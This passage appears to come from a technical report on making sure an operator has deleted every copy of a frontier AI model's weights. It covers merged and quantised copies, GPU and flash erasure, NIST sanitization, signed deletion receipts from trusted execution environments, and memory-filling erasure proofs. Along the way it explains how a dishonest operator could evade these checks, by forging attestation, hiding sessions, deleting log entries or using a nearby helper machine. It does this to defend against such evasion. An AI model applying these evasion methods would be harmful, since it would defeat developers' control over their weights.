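Operators rarely run a model as they receive it. They may quantise it to fit on fewer GPUs, or compile it into a file arranged for one type of chip. Quantising from one byte per weight to half a byte would shrink the 1 TB model to about 500 GB. The smaller model may perform slightly worse, but it is still a working copy. A compiled file that includes the weights is also a copy, although the original software may not be able to open it.

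Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own records. If it adjusts all the weights, the result is a full-sized model that runs without the original. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For one table of weights, W, the adapter consists of two much smaller tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses

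W′ = W + BA

A table with 16,384 rows and columns has about 268 million weights. At rank 16, a typical adapter size, B and A together have 524,288 numbers, or about 0.2% as many. The adapter for a 1 TB model might therefore take up about 2 GB, and it does nothing without the original model.

Engineers often merge the two for speed by calculating W′ and saving it as a new full-sized file. Deleting the original then achieves very little, because the merged model still runs and anyone who has both it and the adapter can subtract BA to recover the original weights, apart from small rounding errors.

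A distilled model is trained on another model's answers, so it learns to behave similarly without containing any of the original weights. The developer may have good commercial reasons to forbid distillation, but a distilled model is not a residual copy, and a search for the original weights will not find it.

Contracts have to settle these cases because the two companies may disagree in good faith about who owns a fine-tuned model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the owner may be the organisation that adapted it. A hospital that spent a year fine-tuning a model could reasonably believe that an order to delete "the developer's model" did not apply to its version. The contract could define a copy as any file from which someone can run the model or a modified version of it, or recover a substantial part of its weights. This definition would cover quantised, compiled, merged and fully fine-tuned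 versions.

An adapter alone falls outside this definition, and the operator has a fair claim to keep it, particularly if it was trained on private records. But an adapter also makes a hidden copy of the original model more useful, so the developer may want it destroyed too after a suspected theft.

### What a reset does to GPU memory

On NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with a confidential mode, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the chip relies on firewalls to keep the host out of a protected region, which can take up about 90% of the memory. The memory chips share a package with the processor, so reading them directly would require cutting open the package and probing its internal connections. NVIDIA considers that attack impractical and does not defend against it.

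NVIDIA's own documents are less clear. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". They probably mean encryption of data entering and leaving the GPU, which they describe elsewhere, although the phrase sounds like encrypted GPU memory.

In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic between the GPU package and the memory chips outside it. NVIDIA does not say this there about the Hopper GPUs or the B200. For the newer Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the full rack, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus and the links between GPUs. It is unclear from either description whether the weights are encrypted in a Rubin GPU's own memory. Until NVIDIA states otherwise, a developer should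 assume that they are readable there.

If GPU memory is not encrypted, destroying a key cannot make the weights in it unreadable, so something has to overwrite them. The serving code can do this before it exits. Data-centre GPUs write to their memory at terabytes per second, so overwriting all of it should take well under a second.

Resetting the GPU is the second line of defence. When the GPU's driver (the software that controls it) exits in confidential mode, it destroys the keys it shares with the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), the GPU then cannot start a new secure session until a function-level reset, which also scrubs the GPU. The operator can switch confidential mode off at any time, but Gu and colleagues report that the change takes effect only at the next reset. An operator therefore should not be able to turn off the protection and read data left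 on the GPU.

The GPU can also scrub part of its memory during normal use. When the driver frees pages, it sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which checks the signature and overwrites the pages. The signature prevents an operator from altering the commands unnoticed. The progress signal sent back is not protected this way, because the security processor can decrypt messages but not encrypt them. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who controls the host could tamper with this signal, but they do not demonstrate an attack. The serving code should read the memory back after overwriting it instead of relying on the signal.

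None of this sets a deadline for wiping the weights. If the operator ends the virtual machine but leaves the power on and never resets the GPU, the old weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks. The firewall should still block access, but a laboratory would have plenty of time to try to extract them from the chip package. Cutting the power normally clears this kind of memory within minutes, although researchers have recovered data from ordinary memory chips shortly after switching them off.

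### Temporary files after a crash

NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* leaves the cleanup of temporary readable files until shutdown, so a crash could prevent it. NVIDIA does not explain what happens to the files in that case, and its *Limitations and Open Questions*, last updated in June 2026, does not mention the problem.

Sometimes only the program that serves the model crashes, and the virtual machine keeps running. The driver also stays loaded if persistence mode is on, as NVIDIA recommends. The driver should scrub the GPU memory that the program was using, but the temporary files remain because the virtual machine hasn't shut down.

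If the whole virtual machine crashes, or the building loses power, the outcome depends on where the image keeps its temporary files:

- **In main memory.** The files disappear with the memory key, so a crash is as good as a clean shutdown.
- **On a disk encrypted with a throwaway key.** The image makes a new random key at each start and keeps it only in memory. After a crash the files are still on the drive, but nobody can decrypt them.
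- **On a disk whose key is in the KMS.** The files survive, and the next virtual machine to receive the key can read them. They remain a residual copy until someone destroys that key.
- **On an unencrypted disk.** Anyone who removes the drive can read the files. This would break NVIDIA's rule that the host never sees readable weights, but a mistake in the configuration could cause it.

The developer builds the image, so the developer can choose either of the first two arrangements. Main memory is simplest if the files fit, and each server in the example has 2 TB of it for a 1 TB model.

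A crash test would show whether the arrangement works. The operator cuts the power while the model is loading, then an investigator connects the drive to another computer and scans it for sequences from the weights. NVIDIA already has a runbook for host reboots, virtual machine restarts and GPU resets, so adding this test would be easy. It would be best to run it before the first real delivery, using a model whose loss would not matter.

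### Why overwriting a flash drive can miss old blocks

A hard disk can write new data over old data, but flash memory must be erased before it can be rewritten. It writes data in small units called pages and erases it only in blocks of many pages. When a program overwrites a file on a flash drive, the drive's controller writes the new version to empty pages and changes its internal map to point there. The old version stays on the chip until the controller erases the blocks that hold it.

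In *Security of IoT Device*, Ahn and Lee (2022) describe other routine work that leaves copies behind. The controller moves data to spread wear evenly and gathers scattered pages into new blocks, and the originals end up in areas that the user cannot reach. An operating system can use the TRIM operation to tell the drive that a file is no longer in use, but erasing wears out the chip, so Ahn and Lee expect a manufacturer that guarantees only 1,000 erasures to make the drive erase infrequently.

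In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure on solid-state drives (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*). They filled drives with recognisable patterns, applied an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

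The drives contained 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. After Wei and colleagues saved 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some files. They tried more than a dozen ways of overwriting a single file, and none worked reliably. Their summary gives a range of 4% to 75% of the file's contents remaining on the solid-state drives, although their detailed results include runs that left well under 1%. Overwriting the free space 100 times did little to help. Strong magnetic fields, which destroy data on hard disks, left the flash chips' data intact.

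Overwriting an entire drive worked better. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still had about 1 GB of old data, or 1% of its contents, after twenty passes.

The drives' built-in erase commands did not always work, though they should have been the best method because the manufacturer knows where a drive stores everything. Eight of the 12 drives reported supporting the commands. Wei and colleagues could not check the result on one of these because it encrypted its data. Of the other seven, four erased everything reliably. Two had a fault that could leave nearly all the data in place, but they reported the failure. The last drive reported success even though all its data remained and a computer could still open the file system.

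These drives are old, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to a server bought in 2026. Newer drives still have hidden space, though. If it were still 6% to 25%, each server with 30 TB of flash would have another 1.8 to 7.5 TB hidden, enough for at least one complete old copy of the model.

Even partial remnants could matter, because all four servers held the same file. If a failed wipe left a random 75% of the file on each server, the worst case in Wei and colleagues' summary, the chance that a given piece was missing from all four would be 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Someone who combined the drives could recover about 99.6% of the model, which might well be enough to run it after some repair.

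### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST sorts sanitization methods into three groups. SEM's *NIST 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* gives definitions close to those in the 2014 edition, and a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch indicates that the 2025 edition keeps the same groups.

Clearing a drive means overwriting all the storage a user can normally address, or resetting the device to its factory state if it does not allow rewriting. This protects against simple recovery tools, but it does not reliably reach the hidden space on a flash drive, so it is a poor choice for a flash drive that has held readable weights. It may be enough for a drive that has only ever held encrypted weights, once the developer has destroyed the key.

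Purging should also prevent data recovery in a laboratory. For flash, it usually means running a command that erases every block or one that destroys the drive's internal encryption key. The block-erase command was still a draft when Wei and colleagues ran their tests, and none of their 12 drives had it. Server drives now mostly use the NVMe interface, which has included a Sanitize command since 2017. The command covers caches and spare flash as well as user-visible addresses, and the drive resumes sanitizing after a power failure.

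The operator's administrators have to send that command to the physical drive. Code in a TEE can normally access only a virtual disk, so it can delete its own files and keys but cannot purge the flash underneath. The command also erases everything else on the drive, including the customer's data, which has to be moved first.

Destroying a drive means making it permanently unusable, for example by shredding or burning it. This is the sensible choice for a failed drive that no longer accepts commands. An ordinary hard-disk shredder may leave flash chips intact, because a chip can be smaller than the pieces the shredder produces. The US National Security Agency's standard for solid-state drives calls for particles no larger than 2 mm. Destroying working server drives is expensive, but the cost is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

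The 2025 edition of NIST's guidance gives less advice on particular devices. NIST said when it announced the draft that it had replaced its descriptions of techniques with a recommendation to follow the latest standards. The main standard for storage is IEEE 2883, published in 2022, which specifies the commands that clear or purge each type of drive. A contract that requires the operator to "purge under IEEE 2883" is therefore more useful than one that requires seven passes of overwriting, a practice that dates from magnetic disks.

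### Verifying the operation and validating the result

A drive can wrongly report that it has finished erasing. According to the data-erasure company Blancco, NIST's 2025 edition distinguishes more clearly between verification, which confirms that the operation completed, and validation, which confirms that the data is effectively gone, and calls for both. The 2011 drive that reported success with its data intact would have passed verification but failed validation.

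Verifying a wipe is mostly record-keeping. The operator saves the drive's status report and notes the method (such as "purge") and the technique (such as "block erase") on the certificate of destruction.

Validation means checking whether any of the data remains. The easiest way is to read a random sample of addresses and confirm that they contain only what the erasure should have left. If one complete 1 TB copy remained on a server's 30 TB of visible flash, each random read would have a 1-in-30 chance of hitting it, and the chance of missing it with 200 reads would be (29/30)²⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. But 200 reads would miss a 1 GB fragment more than 99% of the time, and ordinary reads cannot reach the hidden space.

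Checking the hidden space takes more effort. A laboratory can erase one or two drives of the same model and firmware and take them apart to check the result, as Wei and colleagues did, and the operator can rely on that result for the rest. A 2024 version of the NVMe standard also defines an optional state in which a computer can inspect the flash after a Sanitize command, without dismantling the drive. The changes in NIST's 2025 guidelines include how organisations can establish trust in a vendor's implementation of clear and purge. For a developer, this means asking for test results on the exact drive and firmware version before the servers are bought, because if the erasure is found to fail at the end of the contract, the only option left is to shred the drives.

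Wiping is harder to validate on drives that encrypt everything internally, because taking a drive apart cannot confirm that the key is gone. Wei and colleagues pointed to a combined method called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block, so a laboratory can at least check the erasure. Erasing every block takes longer, but the extra time is well worth it for a drive that held a readable copy of a frontier model.

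### The Mistral leak

All of these methods work only on drives that somebody can find. Even if the early-access customer had purged every server it owned after the Mistral leak of 2024, the strangers who had downloaded the file could still have run it.

The leaked file would also have been hard to inventory. It was a quantised version, so its hash would not have matched the full-precision model's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the company had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so the leaked file had been derived from Llama 2 in two steps, retraining and then quantisation. Mensch also said that it carried a watermark, which may help to identify leaked copies but does not delete them.

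Mistral made little effort to get the file taken down. On the page where a user had posted it, Mensch suggested only that the user might consider giving credit. That was a reasonable response for an older model that was already spreading, but the loss would be far greater for a current frontier model.

Releasing the key only to a TEE would have made this leak much harder, because the employee would have had only an encrypted file to post. If a customer needs readable weights, the inventory should start on the day of delivery and record each person who receives a copy. The inventory gives investigators a short list of people to question after a leak, though it cannot recover the leaked file.

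## Getting a signed deletion statement from the hardware

An operator's staff can sign a statement that they wiped the drives, but they cannot see inside a TEE to confirm what happened to the weights and the data key in its memory. In attested deletion, the code running in the TEE destroys the key and the weights, then signs a receipt stating that it deleted them. The developer checks the signature much as it checks an attestation before releasing a key.

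*Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo) describes ordinary deletion as a "one-bit-return" protocol, in which the user sends a command and gets back success or failure, with no way to check the answer. A signed deletion statement adds evidence of which code produced the answer, on which hardware, and for which request.

### A protocol for model weights

The developer first stops releasing the key, then deals with each session separately. A session starts when a TEE receives the key and ends when that TEE shuts down. The KMS numbers each session when it releases the key.

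1. The developer sends a signed deletion order with a fresh nonce, the name of the key and the session number.
2. Code in the TEE checks the developer's signature and the session number, then stops serving the model.
3. The code overwrites the weights in GPU memory and main memory, deletes temporary files, and reads some of the memory back to check.
4. It erases the data key, along with any key to encrypted storage where the virtual machine saved weights.
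5. It writes a receipt containing the key's name, the session number, the nonce and a list of what it erased. It then obtains a new attestation from the processor that includes a hash of the receipt.
6. It sends both to the developer, waits for an acknowledgement, and shuts the virtual machine down.
7. The developer checks the attestation and the nonce, and marks the session as closed in its key-release log.

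The code signs the receipt before it shuts down, so the receipt cannot cover the shutdown or the GPU reset that should follow. The developer depends on the operator's records for both.

Most of the parts already exist, but the whole is a proposed design.

| Part of the protocol | Status |
|---|---|
| Nonces, attestation and measured code | Established practice in key release |
| Erasing keys and overwriting memory | Established practice |
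| Signing a statement that a key is gone | Shown in a research prototype |
| A receipt that names a model's key, session and nonce | Proposed |
| Matching every receipt to a key release | Proposed |

Two recent drafts, written in the format used for proposed internet standards, come close to supplying the missing parts, but neither covers deletion. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a receipt that a TEE signs after answering a single request. The receipt has many of the fields a deletion receipt would need, including a hash of the model, a nonce, software measurements and a sequence number. But the draft lists proof of data deletion as out of scope. A developer also could not simply add a deletion field, because software that checks these receipts must reject any that contain an unknown field.

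The AIR format also leaves out the GPU. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting an AIR receipt as evidence that a GPU was in its confidential mode. That is a reasonable limit for a first version, but the readable weights are in GPU memory while the model runs, so a deletion receipt would need evidence from every GPU in the server as well as from the main processor.

The other draft, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), expired on October 2, 2026. It links signed records into a chain that starts with the training data and continues through the weights, any quantised version, each deployment and finally the model's answers. Each record contains a hash of the one before it. The chain has no record for the end of a deployment. A deletion receipt could fill that gap by including the hash of the deployment record, so that an auditor could trace the deleted copy back to the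 original weights. The records for quantised versions would also help the developer list the derived copies that still need a receipt.

Tsyrulnikov requires the nonce to come from the party that checks it, since one that the TEE generates gives no protection against replay. If a server has a planned restart during the contract, before the developer has ordered any deletion, the code can ask the KMS for a nonce, erase the weights, and sign a receipt before the server shuts down, but a crash leaves no time for these steps.

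The receipt contains no secrets, so the code can also save it to an ordinary disk. If the network fails when the code tries to send the receipt, the operator can email the file later. The operator cannot alter the receipt without invalidating the signature, but can delete it.

### Publicly verifiable deletion

The closest predecessor of the deletion receipt is a system that Hao and colleagues built for a tamper-resistant chip. They took the idea from electronic voting. US voting machines of the early 2000s produced a total that voters had to accept on trust, and several states eventually abandoned them. Later systems published cryptographic proofs so voters could check the result without seeing the machine's code.

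In their design, the chip generates a private key *d* and never releases it. It publishes the matching public key

Q = d·G

where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating Q from *d* is easy, but working backwards from Q to *d* is infeasible. When the user orders deletion, the chip overwrites *d* and signs a message containing the word "Delete" and Q. If *d* ever turns up, anyone can multiply it by G, compare the result with Q, and see that the chip signed for a deletion that failed.

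The signature can thus be used to prove that deletion failed, but not that it succeeded. Hao and colleagues regard software proof of complete erasure as out of reach, so they aim instead to give the user evidence for a compensation claim against the chip's maker. Their message has no nonce, date or session number, and doesn't need them because each private key exists in only one chip. But a data key for model weights goes to a new TEE session after every restart, so a receipt without a session number could refer to any of those sessions.

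The developer has also had its own copy of the data key, which weakens the receipt as evidence. If the key appeared publicly after the contract ended, the operator could blame the developer's staff, and the receipt would not show who leaked it. The developer can partly fix this by having the receipt name the public half of the temporary key pair that the TEE creates to receive the data key. Nobody outside the TEE should ever have had the private half, so its later appearance would show that the TEE had failed. This would not help if a thief published only the weights.

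Hao and colleagues also let the user audit the chip's encryption, since destroying a key does not help if the chip has hidden another way to decrypt the data. A backdoored chip could compress the data before encrypting it and use the saved space to store a copy of the key, encrypted with a key that an intelligence agency holds. The encrypted file would still be the normal length and decrypt normally. The audit reveals the keys for one message and a proof that they are correct, so the user can check every byte. A developer that encrypts its own weights before delivery does not face this risk with the delivered file, but it might with copies that the virtual machine encrypts again on the operator's disks.

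They tested the system on a smart card with a 5 MHz processor. Deleting a key and signing the deletion statement took 0.73 seconds on average over thirty runs. An audit took 10.8 seconds, about nine of them spent on a single multiplication that the card had no hardware to speed up. They expected the same program to run several hundred times faster on a commercial HSM.

Their assumptions suit ordinary data better than frontier weights. They assume that breaking into the chip costs more than the data is worth, but a frontier model may be worth more than almost any laboratory attack would cost. They exclude chips doctored for a particular customer, but an operator may buy and install its own servers. They also exclude a user who secretly keeps a readable backup, because no scheme based on deleting keys can deal with that.

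### Later schemes for cloud storage

*IPOD2* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) replaces the single "Delete" message with a signed log of the steps. A modified Linux kernel watches for the sequence of operations that a file-wiping program should perform, and records it along with anything else the program does. In the paper's example, the program overwrites the file three times, cuts its length to zero, renames it ten times and removes it from the directory. The user then sends a nonce, and the server's TPM signs values that protect the log against later changes.

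Checking a deletion took 0.45 seconds, nearly all of it for the TPM's signature, and less than 14 milliseconds on the user's side. File size doesn't affect the checking time, because the log records operations, not contents. Overwriting does take longer for larger files. At 250 MB per second, a typical speed for a magnetic disk, three passes over a 1 TB model would take more than three hours.

Zhang and colleagues' system mainly protects the cloud provider. They consider two adversaries, a thief who gets hold of the disk and a customer who falsely accuses the provider of keeping data. They assume that the server starts up with a trustworthy kernel and that nobody attacks it physically or while it is running. The kernel records only operations on files with a special label, so a provider that had secretly made an unlabelled copy could presumably produce a perfect log for the original. Rebooting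 erases the records, so a developer would have to collect them first. The current version does not support flash drives.

*Provable Co-Owned Data Deletion with Zero-Residuals and Verifiability in Multi-Cloud Environment* (Darwish, Markatou and Smaragdakis, 2025) assumes that cloud providers may keep data or falsify proofs, which is closer to the developer's problem. The data stays encrypted except while it is being processed in a TEE, and an HSM holds the keys. Each provider also hashes the stored blocks and combines the hashes in pairs, level by level, into a tree with a single hash at the top. To show that it has overwritten a block, the provider proves that the new block is in the tree and the old one is not.

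In Darwish and colleagues' tests on a laptop, verifying such a proof took 8.16 milliseconds for a tree of 50 blocks, compared with 18.32 for an ordinary hash tree. They give 256 MB as an example block size, which would divide a 1 TB model into about 3,900 blocks. The tree would then have 12 levels instead of six, so verification should still be very quick. They left tests on real cloud TEEs for later.

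The tree describes what the provider should be storing, so a provider can update it correctly and still keep the old block on another disk. Darwish and colleagues argue that without the key in the HSM, any such copy is useless, and so are old blocks that a drive leaves behind when it writes new data elsewhere. The scheme's security therefore depends mostly on the HSM and the TEE. Darwish and colleagues assume that the manufacturers of both can be trusted and that the providers do not work together.

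SevDel, the enclave scheme by Li and Ni, relies on the hardware in a similar way. Its penalty for a leak applies only if the data owner can show that it has obtained the leaked data, so a developer could not invoke the penalty against an operator that kept a model for private use. Li and Ni report no running times.

Astrauskas (2025) applied the idea on a commercial cloud in a master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology, *Patobulintas saugaus duomenų ištrynimo debesų saugykloje metodas*. The thesis's file-deletion service runs on Microsoft Azure and uses AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEE technology that isolates whole virtual machines. Running in the TEE slowed the service, but not enough for a user to notice. The HSM-based key store is expensive, and Astrauskas suggests the method for large companies.

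| Scheme | What the user can check | What the user has to trust | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | A signature for the deleted key, and the encryption | A chip that costs more to break than the data is worth | 0.73 s to delete, 10.8 s to audit |
| Zhang and colleagues | A signed log of each wiping step | The TPM and the provider's kernel | 0.45 s to verify |
| Darwish and colleagues | A proof that a new block replaced an old one | The makers of the HSM and TEE | 8.16 ms to verify, with 50 blocks |

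These experiments dealt with keys and stored files, and none erased a large model from GPU memory. Erasure should still be fast. Main memory takes longer to clear than GPU memory, but a server that writes to it at 100 GB per second can clear 2 TB in 20 seconds. Even with a slow signature, each of the four servers in the running example should produce a receipt within a minute.

### What one receipt proves

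A valid receipt proves that approved code, running in a particular session, reported that it had erased a named key and the weights. If the nonce was fresh, the code made the report after the developer asked for it.

The erasing code can report that it deleted the weights when some remain, because the code itself can be wrong. A programmer might write a loop that clears seven GPUs in a server with eight. Compilers, which turn source code into a working program, sometimes remove an instruction to overwrite memory if the program never reads that memory again, because the instruction appears to have no purpose. In both cases the measurements would match and the signature would be valid, but weights would still be in memory. The developer should test the erasing code on a server where it can inspect the memory, and keep a copy of the exact version it approved.

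Tsyrulnikov similarly warns that the model hash in an inference receipt does not by itself prove that the TEE loaded that model, so someone also has to examine how the attested code loads it. For a deletion receipt, the developer should check that the code clears the memory it used and does not just fill in the expected name.

The receipt covers only places the code can reach. The operator still needs to provide a certificate of destruction for the physical drives, and neither document rules out a readable copy somebody made earlier.

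### Seven key releases and six receipts

Suppose the four servers ran for a year and restarted three times in total. Each start and restart required the key, so the KMS log records seven key releases. When the contract ends, the developer has six valid receipts.

| Release | Server | Reason for the release | How the session ended | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First start | Deletion order | Yes |
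| 2 | B | First start | Planned restart | Yes |
| 3 | C | First start | Planned restart | Yes |
| 4 | D | First start | Deletion order | Yes |
| 5 | B | Restart | Deletion order | Yes |
| 6 | C | Restart | Reported crash | No |
| 7 | C | Restart after the crash | Deletion order | Yes |

If the developer counted servers instead of sessions, it would see a receipt from each of the four and conclude that none was missing. It also has to count distinct session numbers rather than receipts, because code that signs twice for one session could produce seven receipts for six sessions.

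A missing receipt does not prove that the operator cheated, because a server that loses power cannot sign anything, and its memory is soon empty anyway. But the operator could also have paused the virtual machine, reported a crash, and kept the paused copy while starting a new one.

The attestation for session 7 helps narrow down where the weights from session 6 could remain. If both sessions used the same GPUs, the reset required before a new secure session has already scrubbed the earlier weights from GPU memory. The weights might still be in the main memory of a paused virtual machine, along with the data key. If the approved code always erases both from main memory as soon as the model has loaded, little risk remains. If it does not, the developer needs other evidence, such as the server's power records, which the operator controls.

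Matching receipts to key releases works only if the log contains every release. An operator that runs the KMS might release the key an eighth time and delete the log entry. Seven receipts would then match the seven logged releases while an eighth session was still running. The developer can make this harder by keeping the log on its own systems and having the approved KMS software send each entry there before releasing the key. The software can also number the entries and include in each a hash of the previous one, so that a deleted entry leaves a visible gap.

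A receipt that was accurate when signed doesn't prove that the deletion lasted if the operator can restore an earlier copy of the disk that still contains the key. Receipts therefore need the same protection against rollback as leases do.

### If the operator can forge an attestation

A receipt depends on a chain of signatures from the chipmaker, through the processor's signing key, to the measurements of the code that wrote the receipt. Tsyrulnikov likewise requires someone to verify the hardware's attestation separately before an inference receipt counts as evidence that a trusted execution environment (TEE) produced it.

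The developer can do this checking on its own computers, even if the operator runs the verifier for key release. The developer should save the certificates and revocation lists with each receipt, since a court may want to check the signature years later. For inference signatures, Sharif similarly recommends archiving public keys after they go out of use.

The chain fails if anyone other than the chip can produce the chip's signatures. Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on current TEEs. For a developer withdrawing its weights, this weakness has consequences well before the day of deletion.

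An operator able to forge attestation could pose as an approved TEE in the first week of the contract, get the key from the KMS, and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The KMS would log a normal release. When the developer sent a deletion order with a fresh nonce a year later, the operator would sign a receipt with the right nonce, key name and session number. All seven releases would have matching receipts, but the operator would still have a readable copy of the weights.

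Better receipts cannot solve this, because the developer relies on the same kind of signature to release the key and to confirm the deletion. An operator that can forge that signature can also fill in a longer list of erased items or a second nonce. Attestation also has to stay secure after the first day. If someone breaks it in month ten and the KMS is still releasing the key, an operator that has kept the encrypted file can obtain the key.

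Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 research by saying that their TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs. Those replies are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears other tenants or a dishonest administrator. They are not reasonable for a developer verifying deletion, because the operator it is checking would also be in charge of the physical controls.

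The developer can still make forgery harder. It can record the identity of every processor and GPU before delivery, and refuse to issue keys or receipts to any others. An operator could then no longer use a signing key taken from a spare machine and would have to attack one of the four servers. The developer can also ask for the servers to be in a data centre run by an independent company, which would notice if someone opened them. Both measures have to be in place before the developer first releases a key.

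Receipts are more useful against carelessness and ordinary insiders. They can reveal a server that someone forgot to shut down, or a restart missing from the operator's records. An administrator who has passwords but cannot tamper with the hardware should not be able to forge one. How far a receipt can be trusted therefore depends on who had access to the machines, and the developer should record that alongside the signature.

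A receipt's date also affects how strong it is as evidence. If researchers publish an attack in March, a receipt the developer has held since January is better evidence than one that arrives in June from the same unpatched server. The January receipt could still be false if the operator had already found the flaw by then.

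## Testing a machine's memory, and why no test rules out an earlier copy

A signed deletion receipt is worthless if the operator can forge the hardware's signature. A proof of secure erasure avoids this weakness because it does not depend on a secret key inside the machine. The developer writes new data to the machine's memory, then checks that the data is there. If the data fills the memory, no room remains for the weights.

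*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for small, cheap devices such as wireless sensors in factories and water networks. Perito and Tsudik wanted to remove malicious software from a sensor without opening it or adding a security chip. In principle, a developer could use the same test to show that a server no longer holds a model.

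### Filling the memory with random data

In the simplest version, the developer sends enough random data to fill everything the device can write to. The device stores the data, overwriting whatever was there, and then sends it all back. At the moment it answers,

R + H ≤ S

where S is the device's total writable storage, R is the amount of random data it holds, and H is the amount of anything else it has kept. If R equals S, then H must be zero.

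The data has to be random because a device can compress anything with a pattern. A server told to store 30 TB of zeros could record that in one line and use the rest of the space for the weights. *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing* (Husain, Ko and colleagues, 2012) measures how far data can be compressed using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most one random string in 2^100 can be shortened by more than 100 bits, and hiding a 1 TB model would require shortening the data by 8 trillion bits.

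Sending everything back doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short fingerprint instead. The fingerprint is a message authentication code (MAC), which depends on a key as well as the data, and the last part of the random data serves as the key. The device cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else. With an ordinary hash, the device could calculate the fingerprint as the data arrived and discard each piece.

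The device still has to read its whole memory to calculate the MAC. To save time, the developer can check a random sample of blocks. If the device failed to store x of its n blocks and the developer checks t of them, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − x/n)^t

Perito and Tsudik give the example of a sensor with 5,120 blocks, of which 51 are missing. Checking 512 blocks would expose the sensor about 99.4% of the time. (They print 99.94%, which seems to be a slip.)

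In a test of the method on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest MAC took another 28.

### Help from a second machine

Perito and Tsudik assume that the device's storage is fixed, that nobody has modified its hardware, and that it communicates only with the tester during the test. If it could reach a second machine, it could forward the random data there, have that machine calculate the answer, and leave its own memory unchanged. This defeats the early versions of the test. Husain and colleagues also require that the device have no network access to outside storage.

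For sensors, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio so that the device receives signals only from the tester. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. On a server, someone would have to unplug the network cables, and the developer would have to trust that person.

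Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replace isolation with a limit on communication speed. Their test works like this:

1. The device fills its memory, either with random data from the tester or with values that it calculates from a short random seed.
2. The tester asks for one randomly chosen block and times the reply.
3. The tester repeats this for a set number of rounds, and fails the device if any answer is wrong or late.

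The helper can have unlimited memory and computing power, and can talk to the device freely between rounds. But it must be too far away to receive a question and return the answer before the time limit, so the device has to answer from its own memory.

For the version that uses a seed, Bursuc and colleagues prove that a cheating device passes with probability

P ≤ (M′/m)^r + 2^(−w)

Here m is the number of blocks that should fill the memory, w is the number of bits in each block, and r is the number of rounds. M is the number of bits the device actually uses for the test, and M′ is M/w rounded up to a whole number of blocks. The device can hide other data in the remaining m·w − M bits. This bound assumes that a cheating device never guesses. If it can guess, w becomes w − log₂ m − log₂ q throughout, where q is the number of hashes the device can calculate in one round.

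Suppose a device with 100 KB of memory is hiding 6 KB of malicious software. It can hold at most 94% of the blocks, so it has a 94% chance of answering each question. Its chance of passing 112 rounds is below one in a thousand.

The time limit works less well for an AI server, because the limit has to allow for the slowest honest answer. A random read from a flash drive takes very roughly 100 microseconds. In that time a signal in optical fibre travels about 20 km, so a helper 10 km away with the data ready in fast memory could answer just as quickly. Main memory responds in well under a microsecond, which would reduce the helper's maximum distance to about 100 metres, but a helper in the next rack would still be close enough. The developer would also have to put its own timing device beside the server, since it could not measure such short delays from another city.

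Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol can resist an attacker at zero distance from the tester, although one exists for any greater distance. An operator that owns the building can get very close to the tester.

### Filling the four servers

Each server in the running example has 33.5 TB of storage, counting GPU memory, main memory and flash. Sending that much random data over a 100-gigabit link, which carries 12.5 GB per second, takes about 45 minutes if the storage keeps up. The flash may be slower. At 5 GB per second, writing 30 TB of flash takes 100 minutes.

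The developer can generate the 33.5 TB of data from a secret key and recreate any block to check an answer, so it does not need to store a copy. The operator must not learn the key before the test ends, because it could then recreate the blocks too.

Calculating the data from a public seed would avoid the long transfer but needs far more computing. The server would have about 2^40 blocks of 32 bytes each, and the main seed-based method of Bursuc and colleagues would take about 3.6 quadrillion hashes. At 10 billion hashes per second, that is around four days. Their lighter version would finish in about 84 minutes, but the example they give is secure only if the device can calculate fewer than 16 hashes in a round, and this server could calculate 10,000 in a microsecond. Sending random data is therefore the better choice for a machine with powerful GPUs.

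A hidden copy of the 1 TB model takes up only 3% of the server's space, and a version quantised to half a byte per weight takes up 1.5%. The developer therefore has to fill almost all of the space, but the check afterwards is quick.

| Hidden on one server | Share of its storage | Random checks needed to catch it 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 3% | About 230 |
| Quantised model, 500 GB | 1.5% | About 460 |

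The developer has to test all four servers at once. Otherwise the operator could move the copy to a server not being tested, which takes 80 seconds over the same link, and move it back later. The test also erases the operating systems and the customer's data, so the customer would first have to move that data to other storage. The test would not cover anything else on that storage.

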